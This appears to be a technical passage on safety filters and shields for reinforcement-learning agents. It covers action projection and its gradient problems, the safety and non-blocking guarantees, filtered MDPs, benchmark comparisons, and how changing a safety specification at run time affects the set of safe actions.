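Projection complicates learning because different proposals can lead to the same action. With the line at 210 metres, proposals of +0.5 and +0.9 both become −0.49. The train moves the same way and earns the same reward either way, so the gradient of the return with respect to the proposal is zero. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

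If −0.49 is the best safe acceleration, aliasing does no harm in this state. But if braking at −0.8 would earn more, a policy that proposes +0.5 can't learn this from small changes to its proposal, because +0.4 and +0.6 earn the same reward as +0.5. The ray mask from the previous section avoids this problem by mapping different proposals to different safe actions.

With more than one control, projection onto a single boundary loses only part of the information in the proposal. Under the condition u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, the proposals (1, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.5) both become (0.7, 0.3), but (1, 0.4) becomes (0.8, 0.2). Projection preserves changes along the boundary and removes changes perpendicular to it. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the executed action with respect to the proposal, has the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). It is rank-deficient because multiplying it by (1, 1), the direction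 perpendicular to the boundary, gives zero. At a corner where two boundaries meet, the whole Jacobian can be zero.

How projection affects training depends on whether the designer treats it as part of the agent or part of the environment. Markgraf and colleagues compare these two arrangements for actor-critic algorithms, in which a critic network estimates values and an actor network, the policy, uses those estimates to improve.

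An environment-side safeguard is invisible to the agent, so the critic learns the value of every proposed action, including unsafe ones. A perfect critic assigns the same value to +0.5 and +0.9, which leaves no slope for updating the policy. A policy-side safeguard is the last layer of the policy, so the critic learns only the values of executed actions. Its slope may correctly show that braking harder than −0.49 would have a higher value, but the policy update multiplies this slope by the Jacobian of the projection, which is zero for the train.

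Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements, since each proposal leads to the same safe action and next state. For algorithms that sample actions from a distribution and whose critic evaluates only states, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), the individual updates are also identical. The arrangements differ for deterministic policies, which output a single action. For these policies, aliasing should harm learning more on the policy side, because the Jacobian is always exactly rank-deficient, whereas an imperfect critic may still have some slope where the true value is flat.

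### Correcting the policy gradient

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, examined what happens if the learning algorithm ignores the projection. For a deterministic policy π_θ with a critic for executed actions, they show that the correct gradient is

∇J = E[ ∇π_θ(s) · M(s) · ∇_u A(s, u) ],

where A(s, u) is the advantage of u, its action value minus the value of the state, and M(s) is the Jacobian of the projection. Leaving out M generally biases the gradient. The formula credits the policy for changes in its proposal that the filter will undo.

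However, including M does not solve the aliasing problem. The corrected gradient has no component perpendicular to the boundary because small changes in that direction do not affect the return, so the policy can still get stuck at a poor action even though the gradient is unbiased.

For a policy that samples its proposals, the difficulty is a different one. Projection moves whole regions of proposals onto single points of the boundary, so the executed actions no longer have an ordinary probability density. Gros and colleagues show that the algorithm can avoid this density altogether. It combines the log-probability of the original proposal with the advantage of the executed action:

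∇J = E[ ∇ log π_θ(p|s) · A(s, u) ].

If the policy samples +0.5 and the train brakes at −0.49, the update uses the probability of +0.5 and the advantage of −0.49. Both the sample and its probability come from the original policy. Naive masking also takes its gradient from the unfiltered probabilities, but it draws its samples from the filtered distribution.

The results also hold when a predictive filter performs the projection. If the policy samples its proposed actions, any extra term in the filter's objective must not depend on the policy's parameters. Gros and colleagues illustrate this case on one simulated system with two state variables, and do not measure how much an uncorrected algorithm would lose.

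### Penalties and what they achieve

The usual remedy for aliasing with an environment-side safeguard is to subtract a penalty w‖p − u‖² from the reward, where p is the proposed action and u is the executed one. With w = 1, the penalty is 0.99 for proposing +0.5 and 1.94 for proposing +0.9, so the policy again has a reason to lower its proposal. With a policy-side safeguard, a reward penalty would not fix the Jacobian. Some algorithms instead add the squared distance directly to the loss that the policy minimises. This per-sample loss moves a proposal to the edge of the safe action set but no further, and it ignores later interventions.

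Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates the discounted sum of future penalties for each proposed action. Its gradient reaches the policy without passing through the projection and can move the proposed actions into the interior of the safe action set.

They compared these methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, navigating around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table shows each method's average return over seven training runs with TD3, a refinement of DDPG. Higher (less negative) values are better. For the three remedies, the table gives the best result among four values of w.

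| Task | Environment side | With reward penalty | Policy side | With per-sample loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the policy-side safeguard did clearly worse in three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs failed to converge. This fits the prediction about the Jacobian. With a remedy, it caught up. In every task, at least one of the two policy-side remedies matched or beat the reward penalty in the statistical tests. The per-sample loss worked best in navigation, where an obstacle always blocks the direct route and the best safe actions lie on the boundary.

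Choosing the best of four weights after seeing the results makes the remedies look better than they are. The returns also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 20 for most methods in navigation. The per-sample loss's results in the energy task also appear, digit for digit, among the A2C results, so at least one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

The weight matters because a penalty changes the agent's goal. In the pendulum task, raising w from 0.1 to 2 with the reward penalty lowered the return from −13.2 to −45.5. With A2C, the best penalty improved the pendulum's return from −177 to −25, but in navigation every penalty made the agent perform worse, and the largest reduced its return from −19 to −56. An agent that has to pass close to an obstacle is penalized for proposing actions near the safety boundary, even though the filter would have made them harmless.

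Policy-side training also took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long as environment-side training without a penalty, because the algorithm had to differentiate through an optimisation problem. Dalal and colleagues' closed formula avoids most of this extra time where a single linear constraint is enough. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that the plain environment-side safeguard is a strong baseline, especially when a suitable weight is hard to find.

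### Projection in Q-learning

A Q-learning agent with continuous actions could choose the action with the highest estimated value and then project it onto the safe action set. Gros and colleagues show that this generally does not give the best safe action. Suppose that the action value is

Q(u) = −(u₁ − 1)² − 4(u₂ − 1)²

and the safety condition is again u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1. The best action overall is (1, 1), and its projection is (0.5, 0.5), with a value of −1.25. But the safe action (0.2, 0.8) has a value of −0.8. It is further from (1, 1), but it gives up more of u₁, where a deviation costs less. Distance between actions is not a measure of lost reward.

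A second problem is that an agent that executes only safe actions has no data about unsafe ones. Its value estimates for unsafe actions may be arbitrary, and so may the action it passes to the filter for projection.

The correction is to maximise Q directly over the safe action set, both when choosing actions and in the learning target. This is the continuous counterpart of the masked target of Kalweit and colleagues. If Q is correct for all safe actions, the resulting policy is optimal among safe policies. This makes each step harder to compute, because a neural network's value estimate can have many local maxima, while the squared distance that projection minimises has a single minimum over a convex set.

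### Ties, gaps and programs without a solution

Every proposed action has a unique closest safe action only if the safe action set is convex. Suppose the car from the previous section can pass its obstacle by steering between 10 and 30 degrees to either side. The filter changes a proposal of 1 degree to either side into 10 degrees to the same side. A proposal to drive straight is equally far from 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right, so the filter needs a rule to break the tie.

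Either choice is safe, but a policy whose steering output fluctuates around zero may make the car swerve from side to side. If the policy proposes 1 degree to the right, aliasing also means that small changes lead to the same safe action, so they don't show whether the left side might be better. Markgraf and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming a convex safe action set, an assumption they consider mild because designers commonly use convex approximations. Under this assumption, the car would have to give up one side, as with masking. On a non-convex set, a solver may stop at a safe action that is not the closest one, which can reduce performance but not safety.

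It is more serious when the program has no solution. Even under full braking, the train would stop at 200 metres, so if the line is at 190 metres, no acceleration between −1 and +1 satisfies the condition. A solver given these limits reports that the program is infeasible. The closed formula for one linear constraint ignores the limits and returns −1.46, which looks like a valid command. The brakes cannot carry it out, and the train passes the line by 10 metres. Ames and colleagues state their closed form for unlimited controls. Goel assumes that a solution exists, as do Dalal and colleagues.

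A filter's program can be infeasible even when the system can still be kept safe. The predictive filter with a horizon of 19 seconds found no plan for a train that could still stop. Several barrier functions can also conflict with one another or with the control limits. For linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that certify in advance a region where the program has a solution. It also identifies conflicts that no choice of constants in the barrier conditions can remove.

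The train facing a line at 190 metres is in a state outside Inv(G), so better constraints would not help. If the line had been there from the start, a correct filter would have slowed the train earlier. But if the scheduler moves the line from 210 to 190 metres while the train is at 0 metres and moving at 20 m/s, the program becomes infeasible at that moment.

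## What is guaranteed while the specification stays fixed

While the specification stays fixed, an agent that starts in Inv(G) and acts through a correct filter always has a safe action available. This guarantee and several others follow in a few steps from the definitions of Inv(G) and the safe action set. The safety guarantees hold for every policy, trained or untrained.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They compute the shield from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The shield either masks unsafe actions or corrects the agent's choice afterwards. In one version, which Krasowski and colleagues describe, the agent ranks several actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one, or a random safe action if none of the ranked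 actions is safe.

### Safety and non-blocking

By the safety theorem, if the system starts in Inv(G) and the filter executes only safe actions, the system never leaves G. The proof is by induction. The first state is in Inv(G) by assumption. Whenever the current state is in Inv(G), the filter executes a safe action, which by definition keeps the next state in Inv(G) whatever the disturbance. Every state is therefore in Inv(G), which is a subset of G.

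The proof assumes that the filter always has a safe action to execute. The non-blocking theorem shows that it does in every state in Inv(G). From such a state, some way of choosing actions keeps the system in G forever. Whichever state the first of these actions leads to, the remaining choices still keep the system in G. Every state the first action may lead to is therefore also in Inv(G), which makes that action safe.

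*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes shielding as a game in which the controller picks an action and the environment then picks one of the possible next states. By definition, a winning strategy must satisfy the specification and permit at least one action at every point. Without the second requirement, a filter that forbids everything would count as safe.

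No policy is certain to stay in G from a state outside Inv(G). *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves this by contradiction. Suppose some policy were certain to stay in G from such a state, and collect all the states from which it is certain to do so. Under this policy, each of them leads only to states in the collection, so the collection is invariant. Adding it to Inv(G) would produce a larger invariant set within G, but Inv(G) is the largest such set.

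The risk outside Inv(G) may be small. In the cart example, a cart in cell 3 at speed 2 can brake to speed 1, and it passes cell 4 only if it slides. If it slides once in a hundred times, its risk of leaving the permitted track is 1%. The filter still excludes the state because the specification allows no chance of a violation. Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning instead limits violations on average, which allows an occasional crash.

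Krasowski and colleagues state the safety theorem for episodes that may have a fixed length. When the length is fixed, the last state must be in G but does not need a safe action. A train travelling at 20 m/s one metre from the line would pass the check if the episode ended there. This is harmless in a simulation that stops there, but a real train would keep moving.

### Minimal intervention

A filter that permits only full braking satisfies both theorems, but it makes the train useless. The third guarantee concerns how much a filter has to forbid. A safety specification has exactly one maximally permissive filter, which permits precisely the actions in the safe action set.

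Among filters that are safe and never block, exactly one is maximally permissive, which Corsi and colleagues cite as a known result. To prove it, two such filters can be combined into one that permits an action if either of them does. Any action the combined filter permits leads to a state in which at least one of the original filters still permits something, so the combined filter is also safe and never blocks. Combining all such filters produces one that permits everything any of them permits. There cannot be a second maximally permissive filter, because each would have to permit everything the other does.

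A filter based on this result overrides a proposed action only if the action would let some disturbance take the system out of Inv(G), outside which safety is no longer certain. Corsi and colleagues call such a shield minimally intervening. The definition does not specify which safe action the shield executes instead, so both projection and replacement can satisfy it.

"Minimal" applies to each decision separately, not to the whole journey. With the line at 250 metres, a train at 0 metres and 20 m/s may accelerate for one second, which moves its stopping point to 241 metres, 9 metres short of the line. Coasting for a second at speed v moves the stopping point v metres further, so the train cannot safely coast until it has slowed to 9 m/s, which takes 12 seconds of full braking from its new speed of 21 m/s. A stricter filter that had refused the acceleration would have left the policy more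 choice in the following seconds.

Krasowski and colleagues observed a similar effect with projection, which often executes an action on the edge of the safe action set. This tends to leave few safe actions for the next step, and after several unsafe proposals in a row, the set can become very small.

### The best return under a filter

Whether a filter reduces the agent's reward depends on the baseline. Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment, so the agent faces a "filtered MDP" whose states are those in Inv(G). When the policy proposes a in state s, the filter executes φ(s, a), and the reward and next state depend on that action. They assume a "perfect" filter, which always executes a safe action and never changes a safe proposal. This is the maximally permissive filter with some rule for replacing unsafe proposals.

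Their main theorem states that the best return in the filtered MDP equals the best return of any safe policy in the original one. The optimal value function of the filtered MDP satisfies

V(s) = max_a { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the state that follows s under φ(s, a). As a ranges over all proposals, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe action set, because the filter executes only safe actions and a policy can obtain any of them by proposing it. The equation is therefore the same as

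V(s) = max_{u ∈ Safe(s)} { r(s, u) + γ E[V(s′)] },

which describes the best safe policy. Since γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the two values agree. It also follows that a policy within ε of the optimum in the filtered MDP is within ε of the best safe policy, provided that the same filter stays in place after training.

The theorem compares the agent with the best safe policy, not the best policy overall. In the fork example of Kalweit and colleagues, the unsafe branch is worth 3 and the best safe path 2, so an agent under a perfect filter can earn at most 2. Filtering leaves the best achievable return unchanged only if some optimal policy was already safe. Oh and colleagues call it a misconception that safety filtering must reduce performance, but they refute only the claim that a perfect filter reduces it more than the safety requirement itself does. Krasowski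 and colleagues point out that safety and performance often conflict, as driving faster gets a car to its destination sooner but makes collisions harder to avoid.

The assumption of a perfect filter is hard to meet because it requires knowing Inv(G) exactly. A stricter filter can also preserve the best safe return if it allows an optimal safe action in every state, but designers rarely know in advance which actions are optimal. If a filter wrongly blocked the lower path at the fork, the agent could earn only 1.

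The theorem also states that a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards converges on the filtered MDP, which is of the same kind, provided the algorithm's other conditions, such as sufficient exploration, hold there too. Neural-network methods usually have no convergence guarantee to carry over. The theorem does not solve the gradient problems of projection, because it characterizes the best policy but does not show whether small updates will find it.

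### Testing the theorem with imperfect filters

Oh and colleagues tested filtering with a simulated car in the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. One task was to reach a goal without hitting walls or pillars, and the other was to circle as fast as possible within a square. The car's observations contained at least 40 numbers, too many to compute Inv(G) exactly, so the researchers trained a fallback policy and a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe.

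One filter relied on the network's estimate. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted it only if the car came almost to a stop without a violation. Oh and colleagues trained the policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also rewards randomness in the policy. Across five runs per task, the simulation-based filter allowed no violations. The network-based filter allowed some, but fewer than unfiltered SAC or a method that limits expected violations. The filtered agents' final returns matched or exceeded those of both alternatives.

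The experiment supports the safety claim better than the optimality claim. Neither filter was perfect, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. The unfiltered SAC agents also had an incentive to stay safe, because a violation ended the episode and any further reward. In the circling task, agents with the simulation-based filter earned clearly more reward than those without. An unfiltered policy could choose the same actions, so a filter cannot raise the best achievable return. The unfiltered agents must therefore have learned a worse policy.

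The violation counts cover only the training of the task policies, which took 100,000 steps in one task and 150,000 in the other. Before that, the filters' safety policy had trained for two million steps in simulation.

### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees depend on the assumptions that the model is sound, the state is observed, the computation finishes in time, the system starts inside Inv(G) and G stays fixed.

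If the model is not sound, meaning that it omits something the real system may do, the safety theorem fails, as in the example of the wet rails. If the model includes behaviour that never occurs, the system stays safe, but the filter overrides more often than necessary and the return may fall. In traffic, a model that allowed for everything other drivers might do could leave a car with hardly any safe states. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers therefore often settle for legal or passive safety, which does not cover unavoidable collisions caused by others.

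The filter also needs the current state, at least to within known error bounds. Suppose the train's instruments show 20 metres and 20 m/s but may be off by up to 5 metres and 1 m/s. If the line is at 250 metres, a filter that ignores these errors permits coasting. In the worst case, the train is at 25 metres and 21 m/s and stops at 266.5 metres. A filter that allows for the errors permits only hard braking, and with full braking the train stops by 245.5 metres.

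Measurement errors can also break the non-blocking guarantee. If the train is actually in the worst-case state, a second of full braking brings it to 45.5 metres and 20 m/s. Even if the next reading is exactly right, the filter has to allow for 50.5 metres and 21 m/s. From there the train could not stop before 271 metres, so the filter finds no safe action, although the train is in no danger. The filter can avoid this by combining each reading with the range of states it predicted from the previous one.

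The state must also include everything the specification refers to. Cano and colleagues study limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) for systems whose states are positions. They show that a shield must store one position to enforce a limit on speed, two for acceleration and three for jerk, and that in general fewer are not enough.

A filter's correct decision can be useless if it arrives late. At 0 metres and 20 m/s the train may accelerate, but if it coasts for a second before the command takes effect, accelerating puts its stopping point 11 metres past the line. According to Krasowski and colleagues, computing a mask takes time proportional to the number of actions, whereas a fallback controller only has to supply one safe action. If the full check takes too long, switching to the fallback preserves safety but gives up minimal intervention.

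If the system starts outside Inv(G), the filter may have no safe action, and no policy can guarantee safety. Simulators often begin each training episode in a random state, so Oh and colleagues require every training episode to start inside Inv(G).

The induction in the safety proof requires G to stay the same. The filter selects an action that leads into Inv(G), and the next step of the proof starts from that same set. If G changes in between, the system can be outside the new invariant set even though the filter worked correctly. The convergence result also no longer applies, because the filtered MDP is no longer fixed. A new reward function, by contrast, does not require a new filter. Oh and colleagues note that one filter can be used for any number of tasks as long as the dynamics and the forbidden states stay the same.

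### Masking, projection and replacement in one benchmark

The theorems do not determine which design learns best. Krasowski and colleagues compared all three on balancing a pendulum upright and on keeping a simulated quadrotor, a four-rotor drone, hovering in place despite disturbances. They used the same invariant set for all filters within a task. They trained five algorithms with ten random seeds each, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor, and then tested the agents in 30 episodes.

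None of the filtered agents violated the specification. On the quadrotor, the unfiltered agents trained with TD3, SAC and continuous PPO had violation rates of 94% to 96% and average returns between −0.86 and −0.90. The table shows the average returns of filtered agents for four of the five algorithms, with no penalty for unsafe proposals. Replacement here means executing a random safe action.

| Algorithm | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
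|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Deep Q-learning | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 |

The published reward formula produces only positive numbers, so these returns appear to be shifted, and only the differences between them are meaningful. Replacement performed best on average, and Krasowski and colleagues also found it the easiest to implement for continuous actions. But each design did best in at least one row, and the standard deviations reach 0.16, which is larger than many of the differences. On the pendulum, nearly all agents, filtered or not, ended between −0.06 and −0.15.

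Projection also intervened more often than replacement. With SAC on the quadrotor, projection changed the action in 52% of steps and replacement in 5%. Small numerical errors sometimes left the projection program without a solution, so the filter needed a fallback. For these reasons, Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller.

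A constant penalty for unsafe proposals often helped. It raised the return from −0.34 to −0.24 for discrete PPO with projection, although the return fell slightly for TD3 with replacement, from −0.19 to −0.21. Which action the algorithm learned from had a larger effect. For discrete PPO with replacement, the return was −0.13 when it learned from the proposed action and −0.42 when it learned from the executed one. PPO assumes that its data come from its own policy, but replacement executes a random action in place of an unsafe proposal.

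The benchmark first appeared in 2022 and covers two small tasks. For continuous actions, it used masking with a centred box. It did not include the newer masks of Stolz and colleagues, which performed about as well as random replacement or better in Stolz and colleagues' tests. The older comparisons that Krasowski and colleagues survey also disagree with each other. In one, agents learned an adaptive cruise control task slightly faster with masking than with projection. In another, the masked agent reached the goal less often, possibly because it had only three actions.

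### Safe but stuck

None of these guarantees ensures that the agent makes progress on its task. With the line at 250 metres, a train that stops at 200 metres and stays there satisfies the specification. A maximally permissive filter would allow the train to accelerate but would not force it to, and an overly strict filter may not allow it to. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a car whose safety check is too conservative might stand at the side of the road forever.

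A projection filter can also trap an agent. Suppose an obstacle stands directly between a robot and its goal, and the policy always proposes to drive straight ahead. If the closest safe action is to stand still, the filter executes that, the state does not change, and the policy makes the same proposal again. Oh and colleagues mention a related problem, chattering, in which a policy that ignores the filter keeps triggering overrides and the system oscillates. If reaching the goal earns enough reward, the best filtered policy drives around the obstacle, but the policy in use may be far from the best.

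A designer could add progress to the specification, for example by requiring that the train eventually reach a platform at 240 metres. Requirements that something must eventually happen are called liveness properties. Corsi and colleagues note that liveness properties generally lack a maximally permissive filter. For example, a filter could let the train wait for at most ten seconds in total before making it drive to the platform. This filter satisfies the requirement, as would one with a limit of eleven seconds or any other length. But a filter that permits everything any of these filters permits would let the train wait forever.

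Shields for such requirements must therefore be built differently. *Follow the STARs* (2025) presents shields for ω-regular specifications, a class that includes both safety and liveness properties. These shields monitor a learned policy while it runs and can override its actions to make it meet the specification.

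## What an edit does to the set of safe actions

An edit replaces the allowed set G with another set, G′, while the system is running. If the edit takes effect at step k, the system must be in G at every step before k and in G′ from step k onwards. The edit changes which actions are safe, because they now have to lead into Inv(G′) instead of Inv(G), but it leaves the current state, the available actions and the possible disturbances unchanged. Safe′(s) is the new set of safe actions in state s.

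*Online Modifications for Event-based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) follows the same convention. A user's modification replaces the original specification for the rest of the run, and the user may make several modifications. In *AnySafe* (2025), an image supplied at run time specifies the outcome the filter should prevent, such as objects ending up in a particular area.

An edit is a change to the safety specification that the designers don't know about in advance. If they know that a stretch of track closes at ten every night, they can include the time of day in the state and compute one invariant set for the whole timetable. The filter then slows the train before ten.

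### Edits, new dynamics and new knowledge

The safe action set depends on the allowed set G, the dynamics f and the range of disturbances the filter has to consider. An edit changes only G. Wet rails weaken the train's braking, which changes f and removes some states from Inv(G) even though G is the same.

In other cases the world stays the same and the system learns more about it. Feng and colleagues describe a train whose actual acceleration is θu + φ when the controller commands u, with θ and φ unknown. When the controller commands braking of B, the filter assumes a deceleration of B times the lowest possible θ, minus the highest possible φ. If B = 1 m/s², θ is at least 0.9 and φ is at most 0.1 m/s², the assumed deceleration is 0.8 m/s², and the train needs 250 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements raise the lower bound on θ to 0.95 and reduce the upper bound on φ to 0.05 m/s², the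 assumed deceleration rises to 0.9 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to about 222 metres.

Learning that disturbances fall within a smaller range never makes a safe state unsafe, as long as the earlier bounds were correct. A choice of actions that works against every disturbance in the original range also works against every disturbance in the smaller one, so Inv(G) can only grow or stay the same. Feng and colleagues require this of every shield in their framework and do not let the safety condition itself depend on what the system learns. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the system can compute a new shield whenever it observes an adversary's decision. A task that was safe under every possible decision remains safe afterwards.

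Some shields described as "adaptive" address only new dynamics or new knowledge. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) places shields on traffic lights. Each shield is designed to balance the queues at a junction without overriding the main controller too often. In one simulation, the share of cars arriving from one direction rises to 65% after 500 seconds. The system continually re-estimates the probability of each change in the queues, gives older observations less weight, and computes a new shield every 500 seconds. The shields cut waiting times by orders of magnitude compared with the unshielded controller, but their objective stays the same throughout.

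*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the set of safe states fixed. The possible transitions are known, but the shield has to learn their probabilities. Suppose an action's estimated probability of leading to an unsafe state is between 10% and 30%, and the application allows at most 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action but would permit it if more data narrowed the range to between 12% and 18%. Inv(G) stays the same because it depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are.

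A false assumption about the environment can also lead a system to edit its own safety specification. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, neither setting of the pump satisfies both rules. The system then weakens the false assumption and, if no shield exists for the resulting specification, weakens the rules as well.

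Discovering an obstacle can count as new knowledge or as an edit, depending on how the filter treated unseen ground. If it treated that ground as forbidden, finding it clear only adds states to G, but if it treated the ground as free, an obstacle removes states from G, just as a dispatcher's order would. In *Temporal Logic Trees for Model Checking and Control Synthesis* (2020), a vehicle adds "always avoid this obstacle" to its specification for each of two obstacles it senses along its route. Corsi and colleagues likewise give their shield a new G as a robot discovers stationary obstacles. They report that no earlier work on shielding had considered changes to a requirement of the form "never leave G".

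A system has to detect a change in the environment's dynamics from its effects, and Pranger and colleagues suggest statistical tests for this. But a person who edits the safety specification can give the system the exact new rule, and may be able to postpone the edit.

### Tightening and loosening

A tightening shrinks the allowed set and a loosening enlarges it. Their effects on the invariant set follow from a simple fact:

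if G′ ⊆ G, then Inv(G′) ⊆ Inv(G).

To prove that Inv(G′) is contained in Inv(G), take any state in Inv(G′). From there, some choice of actions keeps the system in G′ forever, whatever the disturbances. Every state in G′ is also in G, so the same choice keeps the system in G forever, and the state is in Inv(G).

Tightening the specification can remove safe actions but never add any. An action that is certain to lead into Inv(G′) is also certain to lead into Inv(G), so Safe′(s) ⊆ Safe(s) in every state s.

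An edit may also remove no safe actions. In the cart example, no state with speed 3 is in Inv(G). An edit that limits the speed to 2 removes five states from G but leaves Inv(G) unchanged, so the old filter is still exactly right.

After a loosening, G ⊆ G′, so Inv(G) ⊆ Inv(G′). The old filter keeps the system in Inv(G) and therefore also satisfies the new specification. It always leaves at least one action available, but it may forbid actions that are now safe. Suppose the scheduler moves the train's line from 210 to 250 metres so that the train can reach a platform at 240. With the old filter, the train still has to stop by 210 metres, so it can't reach the platform. Updating the filter late delays the train, and never updating it prevents the train from completing its task, but neither makes the train unsafe.

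When an edit tightens the specification, the old filter may permit actions that are no longer safe. If the line moves from 250 to 230 metres while the train is at 0 metres and moving at 20 m/s, the old filter still permits acceleration. One second of acceleration moves the train's stopping point to 241 metres. If the new filter takes over only then, the train will stop 11 metres past the line even under full braking.

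### The train under four specifications

The table shows what the train can safely do at 0 metres and 20 m/s for four positions of the line. Accelerating needs 241 metres of track, coasting 220 and braking 200. The last column applies to a controller that can choose any acceleration between −1 and +1 m/s² for the next second.

| Line e | Safe actions | Safe accelerations (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 m | accelerate, coast, brake | −1 to +1 |
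| 230 m | coast, brake | −1 to about 0.48 |
| 210 m | brake | −1 to about −0.49 |
| 150 m | none | none |

If the line moves from 250 to 230 or 210 metres, the train is still in the new invariant set. It has fewer safe actions, but a filter for the new specification can keep it safe from then on.

If the line moves to 150 metres ahead of the train, the train still satisfies the new specification because it has not reached the line, but it can no longer avoid violating it. Under full braking, the train reaches the line ten seconds later, still moving at 10 m/s, and stops 50 metres beyond it. Stopping in time would require a deceleration of 1.33 m/s².

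The old filter correctly enforced the old specification. Before the edit, the train could have stopped at 150 metres, 50 metres short of its line, but only if it passed the 0-metre mark at no more than 17.3 m/s. The old specification did not require that limit. A maximally permissive filter for G allows the system to enter every state in Inv(G), including states outside Inv(G′).

Whether the system can obey a tightened specification therefore depends on its state when the edit arrives. For this train, the limit is a line at 200 metres, its stopping point under full braking. Macktoobian and Wonham (2022), in *Automatic Reconfiguration of Untimed Discrete-Event Systems*, study a similar dependence in systems that move between separate states. They ask whether, after a user commands a new configuration, the system is certain to reach, in finitely many steps, a state from which it can make the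 change. The discussion of delayed edits covers the options for a train already past the 200-metre line.

### When the allowed region moves

Many edits remove some states from the allowed set and add others. After such a mixed edit, neither the old set nor the new one contains the other, and the old filter may both permit actions that are now unsafe and forbid actions that are now safe.

In this example, an aircraft that cannot hover or reverse flies on a grid with three columns, A to C, and two rows. Each turn, it moves one cell straight ahead or to its left or right. Its state is its cell and heading. The old specification permits columns A and B, and the new one permits B and C.

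| | Column A | Column B | Column C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old specification | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| New specification | forbidden | permitted | permitted |

Each permitted region is a two-by-two block of cells, in which the aircraft can circle forever. Each cell has two neighbours in the block, and the ban on reversing rules out at most one of them. Every state in either region therefore belongs to that region's invariant set.

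The regions overlap in column B, but the aircraft can't stay there. If it flies from the lower to the upper cell, its next move would have to be a reversal. It can only go to column A, column C or off the grid. The overlap therefore contains no invariant set, although each of its states is in both Inv(G) and Inv(G′). Applying the containment result to each region shows that

Inv(G ∩ G′) ⊆ Inv(G) ∩ Inv(G′),

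but in this example the left side is empty and the right side contains every state in column B.

Enforcing both specifications during the change, as a precaution, can leave the agent with no permitted action. In the lower cell of column B, an aircraft that has just arrived from column A may fly up, because both filters permit that. In the upper cell, the old filter permits only the move to column A and the new filter only the move to column C, so no action satisfies both and the combined filter blocks. Corsi and colleagues give a similar example, in which two filters that never block on their own block when combined.

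The edit is possible if it takes effect when the aircraft reaches column B, where every state has a move that satisfies the new specification. In column A, the aircraft already violates the new specification and may need two moves to reach column B. It can obey the old specification until it gets there.

Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel (2021), in *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs*, state that when a specification changes from "always G" to "always G′", the system must at every moment be under control to satisfy the old specification or the new one. It does not have to satisfy both permanently. *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* presents a technique for computing a controller that brings the system to a state from which it can switch correctly.

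### Why checking the next step is not enough

Checking only whether each action leads to a state in G′ would block actions too late, as with the car and the wall, though it would be the quickest response to an edit. With the line moved to 230 metres, this check would let the train accelerate for nine seconds, and full braking would then stop it 411 metres past the line.

Keeping the old invariant set and adding the new rule, so that the next state must be in both Inv(G) and G′, doesn't ensure safety under the new specification, because Inv(G) guarantees only that the train can go on satisfying the old one. In the example, this check still permits acceleration at the start. One second later the train is at 20.5 metres, well short of the new line, and could stop at 241 metres, short of the old line, but it can't stop before the new line at 230 metres.

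Intersecting the two invariant sets works for a tightening, because Inv(G′) lies inside Inv(G) and the intersection is therefore Inv(G′). But this requires computing Inv(G′), which the shortcut was meant to avoid. For a mixed edit, even the intersection can fail, as in the aircraft example.

### Four requirements for the new filter

A filter for the new specification should satisfy four requirements.

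- It is sound: in every state s, it permits only actions in Safe′(s).
- It is non-blocking: in every state in Inv(G′), it permits at least one action.
- It is no stricter than necessary: it permits every action in Safe′(s).
- It is ready in time: it decides on the first action that the system executes after the edit takes effect.

Only the maximally permissive filter for G′ satisfies the first three requirements. The requirements are still worth separating because a practical method may have to give up one of them. None of the four requirements helps a system already outside Inv(G′).

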